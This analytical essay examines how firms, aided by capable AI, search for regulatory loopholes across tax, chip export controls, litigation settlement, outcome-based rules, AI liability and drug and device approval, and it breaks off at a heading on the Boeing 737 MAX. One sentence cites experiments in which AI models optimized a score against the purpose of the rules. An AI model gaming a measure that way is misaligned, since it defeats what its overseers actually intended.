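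Automated search can help a firm find a better location faster, but some of what the firm would need to move there still moves slowly. A firm can reassign a contract, a patent or the ownership of a subsidiary in a day, and the booked profit moves with it. Moving 500 engineers takes years, and many of them will refuse. A data centre needs land, electricity and a building, and customers mostly stay where they are. Taxes and regulations that depend on staff, equipment or customers are therefore harder to avoid through such a search than ones that depend on where a contract places ownership.

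Under the OECD's 2015 reforms to its transfer pricing rules, legal ownership of a patent no longer entitles an affiliate to all the profit from it. Most of the return should go to the affiliates whose staff develop the technology and control the risks. Since 2019, several tax havens have also applied a standard that requires companies to keep adequate staff and premises there. A firm can meet such requirements by moving a few senior people instead of a whole laboratory, but that is still harder than transferring a patent by contract.

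Capable AI may weaken these tests. If AI systems do most of the development work, a group can run them from whichever country taxes the results least, and the location of its staff will be a poorer guide to where the profit arose. The location of customers would then be a better basis for the tax, but a firm could sell to an independent distributor in a low-tax country and let the distributor resell the product where the users are. A tax on sales to customers would therefore have to depend on where the final buyer is.

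### Renting chips in another country

Governments also try to close loopholes outside tax, as with export controls on computer chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Greenberg Traurig explains that in November 2023 the United States extended the licence requirement to buyers in any country whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese company could then no longer avoid the restriction by buying through a foreign subsidiary, but it could still rent the use of chips that someone else owned.

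The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This loophole let data centres in South-East Asia legally supply computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which did not have to import the chips, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports that may hit*.

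The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It aims to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of computing performance to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. The 12-million-unit threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that counts for about 15,800 units.

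A Chinese firm could stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of fifteen sites, for a total of 10,500. To prevent this, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. Training one large model across fifteen sites would require such links, but the firm could run finished copies of a model for customers while keeping the sites separate. The threshold is a rule, but officials have room for judgement in deciding which sites are linked, much as they do with an anti-abuse backstop.

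Other routes remain. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the systems online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts are exempt. This gives a firm a reason to describe other work as recommendation. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A firm can also buy the output of an American model instead of the chips to train its own. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supply Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026).

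Even so, the rule seems to have had quick effects. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Nanos and colleagues relay reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused related loans. These accounts are only weeks old and come partly from unnamed sources, but they are consistent with equipment being harder to replace than contracts, since a tenant can quickly sign a lease elsewhere but still has to find a large number of advanced chips there.

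The chip rule also needed no agreement from other countries. The United States controls a product that data centres everywhere want, and its rules still apply to the chips after the first sale. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. No country has comparable control over booked profit, which may be why the tax project took so much longer.

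### Whether slow coordination works

The minimum tax took effect eleven years after the OECD project started. The chip controls, which one government wrote alone, left the rental gap open for four years. People who think lawmakers always lag behind can cite both delays, as well as the exemption that American corporate groups won two years after the minimum tax began.

Those who hold the opposing view give more weight to the minimum tax. The fifteen actions mostly closed particular routes, and a firm could look for another. A minimum rate reduces the gain from every route at once, including undiscovered ones, so governments can make a scheme less profitable without understanding it. An OECD study in 2024 forecast that the tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year and cut the share of multinational profit taxed below 15 per cent from about 36 to 7 per cent. Bermuda, which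 had no corporate income tax for most of its history, introduced one of 15 per cent for large groups in 2025.

That forecast assumed that American groups would be covered. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a briefing for a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, Milin and Georges nevertheless consider the compromise better than abandoning the tax. That seems right as long as low-tax countries keep collecting the top-up tax themselves. If several of them stopped collecting it from American groups, the firms that shifted the most profit in 2015 would regain most of their old tax saving.

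The evidence supports slow coordination much more strongly when it lowers the value of loopholes than when it closes them one at a time. Even with a minimum rate, firms in the royalty example can still gain 10 million from a search that costs almost nothing. The exemption may at least help researchers measure the tax's effects, because from 2026 they can compare American groups with others in the same havens. They will have to wait for the data, since the OECD usually publishes country-by-country statistics about three years after the profits arise.

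## Litigation statistics on who gains from vague law

Settlements don't change a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent, but they can affect the meaning of a standard, which depends on the cases that judges decide. The parties have a lot of control over which cases those are, and Marc Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* explains who benefits from this control.

Galanter divides parties into repeat players, who litigate similar cases many times, and "one-shotters", who rarely go to court. An insurance company is a repeat player, and someone injured in a car accident is a one-shotter. Repeat players have specialist lawyers, write the contracts that are later disputed in court, and can lose some cases without serious harm. They can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. One-shotters want the best result in their only case, so they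 will usually accept a good offer whatever its effect on the law. Galanter therefore expected that precedents would tend to favour repeat players.

Galanter's example, from a 1966 study by Stewart Macaulay, is a US statute that required car manufacturers to treat their dealers in good faith. The manufacturers settled when the facts favoured the dealer and went to court when they didn't. Macaulay thought a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. The extra $30,000 pays off if the precedent saves the manufacturer $1,000 in each of more than 30 later disputes. A dealer with only one dispute has no later disputes in which to recover the extra money.

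### How settlements loosen a standard

Suppose a law requires manufacturers to give dealers "reasonable" notice before ending a contract. One manufacturer has ten disputes, in which it gave 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 days' notice. Judges would accept 60 days or more and reject 50 or less. The manufacturer settles the five cases it expects to lose and wins the other five, so the published record shows five wins and no losses.

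Ten decisions would have shown that the limit lies between 50 and 60 days. The five published ones show only that 60 days is enough, so the limit could be anywhere from 0 to 60. A judge or adviser who guesses the middle of that range will put it at 30 days. Prediction software trained only on the published cases may predict that manufacturers will win every time. If a judge later relies on this record to accept 40 days, the standard itself becomes more lenient.

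The manufacturer may have brought about this change at no extra expense, because it would have lost the five settled cases anyway and settling saved the legal fees. It also knows about all ten disputes, so it can predict the next decision better than anyone who relies on published cases.

If the law had required 60 days' notice, the settlements would have changed nothing, because every dealer could read the number. Selective settlement can also affect rules, because courts interpret their wording, but it has more influence where the legislature has left more for judges to decide. Galanter did not consider selective settlement the main influence on the law. Judges have their own legal traditions and preferences, and only a small fraction of lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the law is.

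The most direct evidence comes from *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, which examines court opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a US law that gives workers time off for illness and family care. Workers who use the law successfully often get their benefits without a judgment, so their successes are missing from the record that later judges consult. The article calls this "losing by winning". It also explains how early opinions might influence later ones.

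### Who wins in court

Most statistical studies of Galanter's theory measure who wins rather than how courts come to interpret the law. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) sampled 5,904 decisions of 16 US state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970. These courts upheld about 60 per cent of the decisions they reviewed, so a party that mostly defends appeals will look successful whatever its resources. Wheeler and colleagues corrected for this by calculating a "net advantage". City and state governments won 48.2 per cent of the appeals they brought, while their opponents won 36.4 per cent of the appeals against them, a net advantage of 11.8 percentage points for the governments.

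Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999) applies the same measure to published decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1925 to 1988. It also reports results from the Canadian Supreme Court.

| Net advantage, in percentage points | US state supreme courts | US federal appeals courts | Canadian Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | – | +25.6 | +20.4 |
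| State, provincial or city government | +11.8 | +15.6 | +3.7 |
| Business | +3.1 | −2.8 | +15.0 (large), −5.9 (other) |
| Individuals | −1.5 | −12.6 | −9.6 |

Governments benefit much more consistently than companies. In the federal appeals courts, businesses had an advantage of 6.3 points over individuals, while the federal government had an advantage of 34.5 points over them. Part of the government's lead comes from weak criminal appeals, but it was still 26.7 points in civil cases. In the state courts, businesses had an advantage of only about two points over individuals.

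The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals had a net advantage of 13.7 points and governments a disadvantage of 10.8. *Whither repeat players?* (2023) examined 9.8 million Russian commercial disputes from 2012 to 2019 and found that firms that litigated more often tended to do worse. Some were in court often because they treated their partners unfairly and kept getting sued. In *'To Have and Have Not'*, Khan found that wealthy people brought more lawsuits in early civil courts but were no more likely to win them. By contrast, Stacia Haynie, Kirk Randazzo and Reginald Sheehan report in UVA Press' *Authors' Corner* that, in more than 15,000 decisions by the highest courts of six countries, national governments had a substantial advantage and businesses that spent more were significantly more likely to win.

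In tax cases the government is a repeat player too. Galanter lists the IRS against a taxpayer as a typical dispute between a repeat player and a one-shotter. He also reports that in the 1960s the government was selective, appealing only about a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the US Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought. These figures cover all kinds of law, so they can't show how large the advantage is in tax.

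A vague tax standard may therefore become too strict for small taxpayers, because the authority can choose to litigate against those with the worst facts, like Sunil Patel, the eye surgeon with the damaging emails. Like the authority, a multinational with capable AI is a repeat player. If both settle the cases they fear losing, judges will decide few cases and the standard will stay vague.

### Why win rates are hard to interpret

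Settlements also distort the statistics. Wheeler and colleagues discuss an argument, which they trace to Priest and Klein (1984), that rational parties settle one-sided cases and go to court only over close ones. Suppose firms have 1,000 disputes and would lose 600 under a strict standard but only 100 under a lenient one. If the parties settle all but the 40 closest disputes, each side will win about 20 under either standard. The win rate is about 50 per cent both times, so it doesn't measure how strict the law is.

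A high win rate is also ambiguous, because a firm may win 90 per cent of its cases thanks to favourable law, better lawyers, or a habit of settling the cases it is likely to lose. Net advantage corrects for the tendency of higher courts to uphold decisions, but not for settlements. Wheeler and colleagues also ignored the content of the courts' opinions. They count a company that lost an appeal but persuaded the judges to rule narrowly as a loser, even if the narrow ruling helped it in many later disputes.

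The win-rate studies are therefore good evidence that governments do well on appeal, but weak evidence that repeat players shape the law in their favor. They don't confirm or refute the five-to-nil example.

### Cheap legal help and large computing budgets

In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer and Songer combined court statistics with interviews with more than 60 federal appeal judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers, and that these lawyers independently contribute to their success. Cheap AI that writes good briefs for everyone could remove some of that advantage.

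More people already sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, report that the share of US federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, stayed at about 11 per cent for two decades and rose to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. Using a detector, they found AI-generated text in 18 per cent of a sample of complaints from early 2026, including some by lawyers, and in almost none from before 2023. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive, but find the timing hard to explain without AI.

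These lawsuits have probably done little so far to correct the published record. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals by judges from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Clear wins stayed below 1 per cent. Settlements create no precedent, and a dismissal may add a decision in the defendant's favour. Many dismissals concern procedural mistakes and do little to clarify the standard, but software that only counts wins and losses would still count them as evidence that defendants usually win.

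Better drafting has not obviously helped either. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI writing in self-represented plaintiffs' complaints, mainly in civil rights cases. Complaints with strong signs cited more legal authorities, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of these complaints, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. This may be because people with weaker claims used AI more. Some plaintiffs also rely on precedents that a chatbot invented. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database that recorded 52 rulings on improper use of AI in February 2026, up from two a year earlier. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

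The new plaintiffs are also mostly absent from the fields where firms have the most reason to look for loopholes. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was 2.5 percentage points higher in 2025 than the 2010 to 2022 average in contract cases, but only 0.5 points higher in intellectual property cases.

Even an excellent AI lawyer wouldn't change what a one-shotter wants. If a manufacturer offers a dealer full compensation, an AI loyal to the dealer will recommend accepting it. Galanter cites a Detroit survey that asked people how they had wanted to resolve their most serious problem. Only 4 per cent of those with a problem over an expensive purchase wanted justice or vindication of their rights, compared with 31 per cent of those who had suffered discrimination. Selective settlement should therefore work less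 well in discrimination cases, where more plaintiffs may turn down the money.

A larger computing budget helps a repeat player decide which cases to settle. For example, a firm with 100 disputes, half of which it would win in court, could settle every case it expects to lose. According to research that Wheeler and colleagues cite, most lawyers preparing appeals in one northern US state in the 1970s could not predict the result, and even the judges' own clerks found it very difficult.

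| Accuracy of the firm's forecasts | Published wins | Published losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 100% | 50 | 0 |

The firm can't skew the record if its forecasts are no better than chance. Better forecasts make the record more one-sided and the strategy cheaper, because the firm settles fewer cases it would have won. At 60 per cent accuracy it pays settlements in 20 such cases, and at 100 per cent in none.

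The firm can also wait to see who the judges are. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, studied about 640,000 federal appeals decisions and found that judges nominated by Democratic presidents tend to side with the party that seems weaker. A company facing an individual could settle if it drew several such judges and otherwise continue the appeal.

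AI could also help one-shotters act together. If one system advised thousands of dealers, it could detect that manufacturers always settle when the notice was 50 days or less, and advise the next dealer to hold out for a better offer. Galanter had heard that settlements already worked as a kind of precedent in car accident cases, because the lawyers shared information about them. But the system could learn only from its clients' disputes and those in public court files. Knowing the pattern would mainly help dealers get more money, and the published law would stay the same until one of them refused to settle.

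### Possible remedies

Legislatures could require firms to publish their settlements. In the example, five published settlements for notice of 10 to 50 days would show where the manufacturer thought the limit was. However, firms also settle strong cases to avoid legal fees, so a settlement is a less reliable guide than a judgment. A manufacturer could exploit this by settling a few cases with 70 or 80 days' notice to obscure its view of the limit. Firms would also pay some claimants less if they could no longer buy secrecy. In tax, an actor searching for loopholes could learn from published settlements which arguments the authority prefers not to test in court.

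A public agency could instead bring test cases. Unlike a dealer, it cares about future disputes, so it could refuse to settle and take the 50-day case to judgment. The manufacturer could still try to end the case by paying everything the agency demanded. Legislatures could let courts rule on the legal question anyway, but American federal courts generally need a live dispute, which is why the nationwide order in *Mann Construction* did not survive. Agencies also have limited budgets and choose cases for their own purposes. An agency that litigated only cases it was sure to win would create a record as one-sided as the manufacturer's, but too strict.

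Courts could also resolve doubt against the party with more resources. They would then reject any notice shorter than 60 days unless an earlier decision had accepted it. This 60-day limit would be much closer to the true one than the 30 days that a reader of the published cases might guess. But a rich firm could act through a small subsidiary, and in tax the government usually has more resources than its opponent, so the presumption would help most multinationals. It would also make the same conduct legal for one party and illegal for another.

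A narrower version would apply to any party that had settled similar disputes in private, including a tax authority. The manufacturer would have to disclose its five settlements or accept that the court would hold the gap in the record against it. This would target the cause of the skewed record instead of the manufacturer's wealth, but a court could enforce it only if it could find secret settlements.

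## Case studies of regulating outcomes

Judges have to decide what counts as "reasonable" notice, so a firm can skew the term's meaning by settling selected cases. Lawmakers can avoid that question by requiring a result and leaving the means to the firm. If a law bans three ways of dumping mercury, a factory can look for another, but a limit on the mercury in the river applies however the mercury got there. The 15 per cent minimum tax likewise applies to a low tax bill whatever scheme produced it.

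This approach, called outcome-based or performance-based regulation, works only if the result that officials measure is the result the public cares about. The two can diverge widely, as they did in the SocioHack experiments, where AI models optimized for a score at the expense of the rules' purpose. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the case for the approach is still largely theoretical, and that the approach can fail badly when nobody can properly define, measure or monitor performance.

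A regulator can choose the wrong measure even when nobody is trying to cheat. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese describes an American requirement that medicine bottles be hard for children to open. The first compliant bottles were hard for adults to open too, so some people left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the bottles. They made a similar mistake with air bags, which they first tested only on dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed the test created extra risks for children and smaller adults.

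### Volkswagen's engine software

Volkswagen met an outcome rule only while officials were measuring. Cars sold in the US must keep their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm health, below a limit in a standard test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

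Volkswagen's software detected a pollution test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. According to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track" the federal test procedure. Makers of diesel truck engines had earlier used a similar trick to save fuel.

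Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA added checks for software that cheats emissions tests in September 2015, and the European Union began to require road tests for new car models in 2017. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion for civil claims, together about $7,300 per car, in addition to other settlements.

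US law bans such "defeat devices", so Volkswagen broke the law rather than exploiting a loophole. But a firm with capable AI might get some of the same benefit legally. Suppose officials always test cars at between 20 and 30 degrees. The firm's AI simulates a million engine settings and picks the cheapest one that passes. That engine may well be dirty on a winter morning, although nobody programmed it to recognise a test. Regulators could respond by choosing the test conditions at random once the design is final. Unlike a random legal limit, this would treat firms fairly, because they would all know the limit and could meet it by building an engine that is clean in all conditions.

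### Banks that estimate their own risk

Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, was meant to make banks' capital match their risk, but it let large banks measure that risk with their own models, subject to a supervisor's approval. If a bank's model gave a borrower a lower probability of default, the bank needed less capital to absorb losses on the loan.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied loans by German banks, 45 of which chose to use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. These banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a company might have a loan from one bank that was already under the new system and a loan from another that was not yet. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the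 bank's required capital.

The banks' estimates of default rates were also lower than the actual rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76 per cent. They charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Banks that were short of capital, and so had most to gain from low estimates, made the lowest ones.

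Behn and colleagues argue that the banks took advantage of the discretion the system gave them, but do not allege fraud. Capable AI would give a bank far more models to choose from. If the AI can build 1,000 defensible models of the same loans, the bank can submit the one that requires the least capital, and a supervisor who examines only that model may find nothing wrong with it.

The same kind of regulation has worked better recently. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared European banks' default predictions with actual defaults from 2017 to 2024. On average, the banks predicted about 1.5 times as many defaults as occurred.

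If a bank predicts that 1 per cent of 1,000 borrowers will default in a year, it expects ten defaults. If borrowers default independently, 20 or more defaults would happen by chance only about once in 300 years, so a year with 20 suggests that the prediction was too low. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so one bad year is weaker evidence of a poor prediction. Under a test that assumes independence, banks had set the risk too low for 16.7 per cent of their lending to small and medium-sized businesses. When Casellina and colleagues allowed for clustering, the figure fell to about 3 per cent.

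Supervisors can now check the banks' predictions systematically, which is the main difference from the German case. Since 2017 banks have had to report predicted and actual defaults for each grade of borrower in a common format. Casellina and colleagues also think that better data and larger safety margins probably explain why the share of loans with understated risk has fallen. Their study can't show that the reporting caused the improvement, and several good years could make the predictions look more cautious than they are. Some banks also did much worse than the average, predicting only about half the defaults that occurred. Still, a bank that understates risk now produces evidence of it within a few years, because banks make thousands of loans and some borrowers default every year.

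### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A building's defects can take much longer to appear. In 1993 New Zealand introduced a building code that specified how buildings had to perform and let builders use any method officials accepted as meeting it. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, describes how builders then put up Mediterranean-style houses without eaves, often with a solid outer cladding and no gap behind it for water to drain. Wind drove rain into the cracks, where it got trapped and rotted the timber frames. From 1995 many frames were made of untreated timber, which rots faster.

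A 2009 report for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed (range 22,000 to 89,000) and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* mentions estimates of up to NZ$33 billion. Layton argues that the reform's net cost was well below NZ$11.3 billion, partly because that figure is in 2008 prices, which were about twice those of 1991, and because it leaves out the reform's benefits.

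Many owners could sue only the local council that had approved the work, because the builders had gone into liquidation or could not be found. Each party at fault was liable for the whole loss if the others could not pay, so councils paid much of the bill. The government later offered to pay a quarter of the repair costs if the council paid another quarter, leaving owners to pay the other half.

An article in the trade magazine Building Today defends New Zealand's building code, arguing that no leaky building complied with it. If so, the code required the right result, but officials had no reliable way to tell whether a new wall would stay dry for decades. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-Based Regulation* also blames weak feedback from local councils and confusion over who was responsible for spotting failures. New Zealand kept the outcome-based approach but adopted a more conservative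 version in 2004, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

Outcome rules failed in these cases because firms gamed the measure, because the harm appeared too late, or because those responsible could not pay. An actor searching for loopholes would make gaming much worse, since it can try thousands of designs or models against a known test. It can also arrange to be unable to pay, for example by using a new company for each project and closing it before anyone discovers the defects. It has less influence over how long a wall takes to rot, but it could choose designs whose defects usually appear after the deadline for lawsuits.

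### Liability and the limits of a firm's wealth

Strict liability, the purest kind of outcome rule, makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The firm can't game a test, because the court looks at the harm itself. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and flying rubble from a dynamite blast, and argues for treating the most advanced AI in much the same way.

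But, as Richard Posner pointed out, whoever causes a disaster can rarely pay for all the damage. Lawyers call a firm in this position "judgment-proof". Suppose an activity has a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs 200 million would halve that chance. The precaution is worth 500 million to the public. But a firm with assets of 2 billion can lose only 2 billion, so the precaution saves it 10 million on average, and the firm has no financial reason to spend 200 million on it.

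| Amount that the firm and its insurer can lose | Average saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| 2 billion (no insurance) | 10 million |
| 22 billion (with 20 billion of insurance) | 110 million |
| 40 billion | 200 million |
| 100 billion | 500 million |

Compulsory insurance helps only up to a point. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion. Even if the insurer passed on its whole saving as a lower premium, the firm in the example would gain only $110 million from a precaution that costs $200 million. An actor looking for loopholes could also move the activity into a subsidiary with assets of $50 million, which would reduce the saving from the precaution to $250,000 if the subsidiary were uninsured. If the law required insurance, the actor could buy the policy from an insurer it owned, as Sunil Patel's businesses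 did, and the group would still bear its own risk.

### Proposals for AI developers

Supporters of liability for AI developers argue that it does not require officials to know which precautions work. The Institute for Law & AI, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), points out that liability rises automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know most about them.

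The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a model bill for US states in July 2026. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer that had contributed to the model, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to their customers.

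The bill defines its outcome clearly, but it needs rules to define who is liable, and those rules have gaps. It covers developers that have used more than a threshold amount of computing power in a training run, with 10²⁶ operations suggested, so a developer could avoid liability by staying just below the threshold. It also covers companies that control a developer's daily AI work but exempts passive investors and licensors. A group could therefore protect its money by keeping it in a parent company that takes no part in that work. For models that anyone can download, the strict liability covers only foreseeable harm within five years of release.

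The bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets either. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the proposal, warns of harm too large for any victim, user or insurer to absorb.

Opponents want to shield developers from some of this liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to holding developers liable when users misuse their models, and would protect developers that join a private system of oversight. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer's liability would then depend largely on whether it had published these documents.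 OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, but the state senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026.

Other proposals try to put more money at stake. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company could not. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. In the example, the firm with 2 billion would still save only 10 million by taking the precaution, but its competitors would have up to 98 billion at stake and good reason to press for the precaution or help pay for it. However, they might not be able to see what the firm was doing. Friedman would also set each company's share with a formula that could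 include its computing power and AI revenue, both of which a company can reduce on paper without making its models safer.

Trout thinks that the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion but that many start-ups could not. This assessment is based on 2025 figures, and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since. Trout also considers the race for market share at least as important as limited assets, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout, who works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialist insurer that the developers might own jointly. Developers could not use an insurer owned by a single company.

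Experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, report that most cyber insurers base their prices on a customer's revenue and industry, because checking its security is difficult and expensive. If AI insurers did the same, the firm in the example would pay the same premium with or without the precaution, and its saving would fall from 110 million back to 10 million. A specialist insurer with only a few customers could afford to examine each one closely, but it would have little data on past catastrophes. Unlike a bank's predictions, a prediction that a disaster will happen once in 1,000 years can't be checked against a few years of results.

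Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and reports of harm without waiting for insurers to act. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favours a role for liability but accepts that lawsuits after the event cannot prevent every harm and that other regulation has to supplement liability.

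## Case studies of approval in advance

Audits, insurance and liability all leave a firm free to start a dangerous activity, whereas prior approval forbids the activity until an authority permits it. Suppose a law bans the release of 200 named chemicals into a river. A factory can look for a harmful chemical that the drafters forgot and release it legally. If the law instead bans the release of every chemical except approved ones, the forgotten chemical is banned too, so the factory gains nothing by finding it.

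An actor searching for loopholes will therefore look elsewhere. It can argue that its product doesn't need approval, or that the product is so similar to an approved one that a quick check is enough. Failing that, it can shape the evidence it submits.

### Medicines

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts evidence that it is safe and effective, usually from controlled trials in patients. The sedative thalidomide shows the strength of requiring approval first. Companies sold it in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, but the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data. She still hadn't approved it in 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The approval requirement had kept it off the American market without any law having to list it as dangerous.

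Some sellers avoid the need for approval by keeping their products outside the legal definition of a drug. A 1994 US law lets companies sell dietary supplements without FDA approval if they don't claim to treat a disease. A herbal pill that "supports joint health" needs no approval, but the same pill needs it if the label says it treats arthritis. An AI could write any number of claims that come close to promising treatment without doing so. Such claims would be less useful to the maker of a new synthetic drug, which doesn't count as a supplement whatever the label says.

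A company could also exploit the system by choosing which results to submit. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work in any one trial. It would pass two trials in a row only once in 1,600 attempts. But a company that ran 20 trials and submitted the best two would have about a 9 per cent chance that both appeared to show the drug working. The FDA guards against this by requiring companies to report all their trials, and it expects them to choose the method of analysis before they see the results. AI makes choosing the method in advance more important, because it can analyse the same data in thousands of ways in an afternoon. It can't produce new trials as easily, since a trial needs real patients and takes months or years.

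### Devices cleared by comparison

Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, reports that only about 2 per cent of the medical devices that need FDA review before sale go through full approval or a variant of it. The other 98 per cent use the easier "510(k)" route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, as may its own predicate, and so on back to devices that were on sale before Congress created the system in 1976.

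DePuy's ASR, a hip implant in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup, took this route. In *K040627* (2005), a summary of its application for the cup, DePuy Orthopaedics claimed equivalence to its own Pinnacle metal-on-metal liners, among other products. The ASR's metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

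*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, traced the implant's predicates and found 95 devices. Many such predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, so clearance meant only that the FDA considered a new device no worse than an older one. The article also points out that a device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has recalled it, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

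Small changes can add up to a large one over a long chain of comparisons. If each new hip sheds 5 per cent more metal than its predicate, the amount doubles after fifteen steps, although no single step looks large. The FDA could prevent this by comparing every new hip with the last one tested in patients. If it allowed a total increase of at most 20 per cent, the maker would need a new trial for the fourth step.

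The maker also chooses the predicate. A human adviser may know a few dozen candidates, but an AI could read every clearance the FDA has published and find the device that makes the new one look least new. It could also use one predicate to justify the new device's shape and another to justify its material, even if no patient had ever received a device that combined them.

Shapiro still thinks the 510(k) route is right for most devices. A slightly better syringe doesn't need years of trials, and requiring them would keep many small improvements off the market. The hip cases are a stronger argument for excluding high-risk products from the route than for abolishing it. In 2016 the FDA excluded metal-on-metal total hip replacements, so makers now have to apply for full approval.

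### The Boeing 737 MAX

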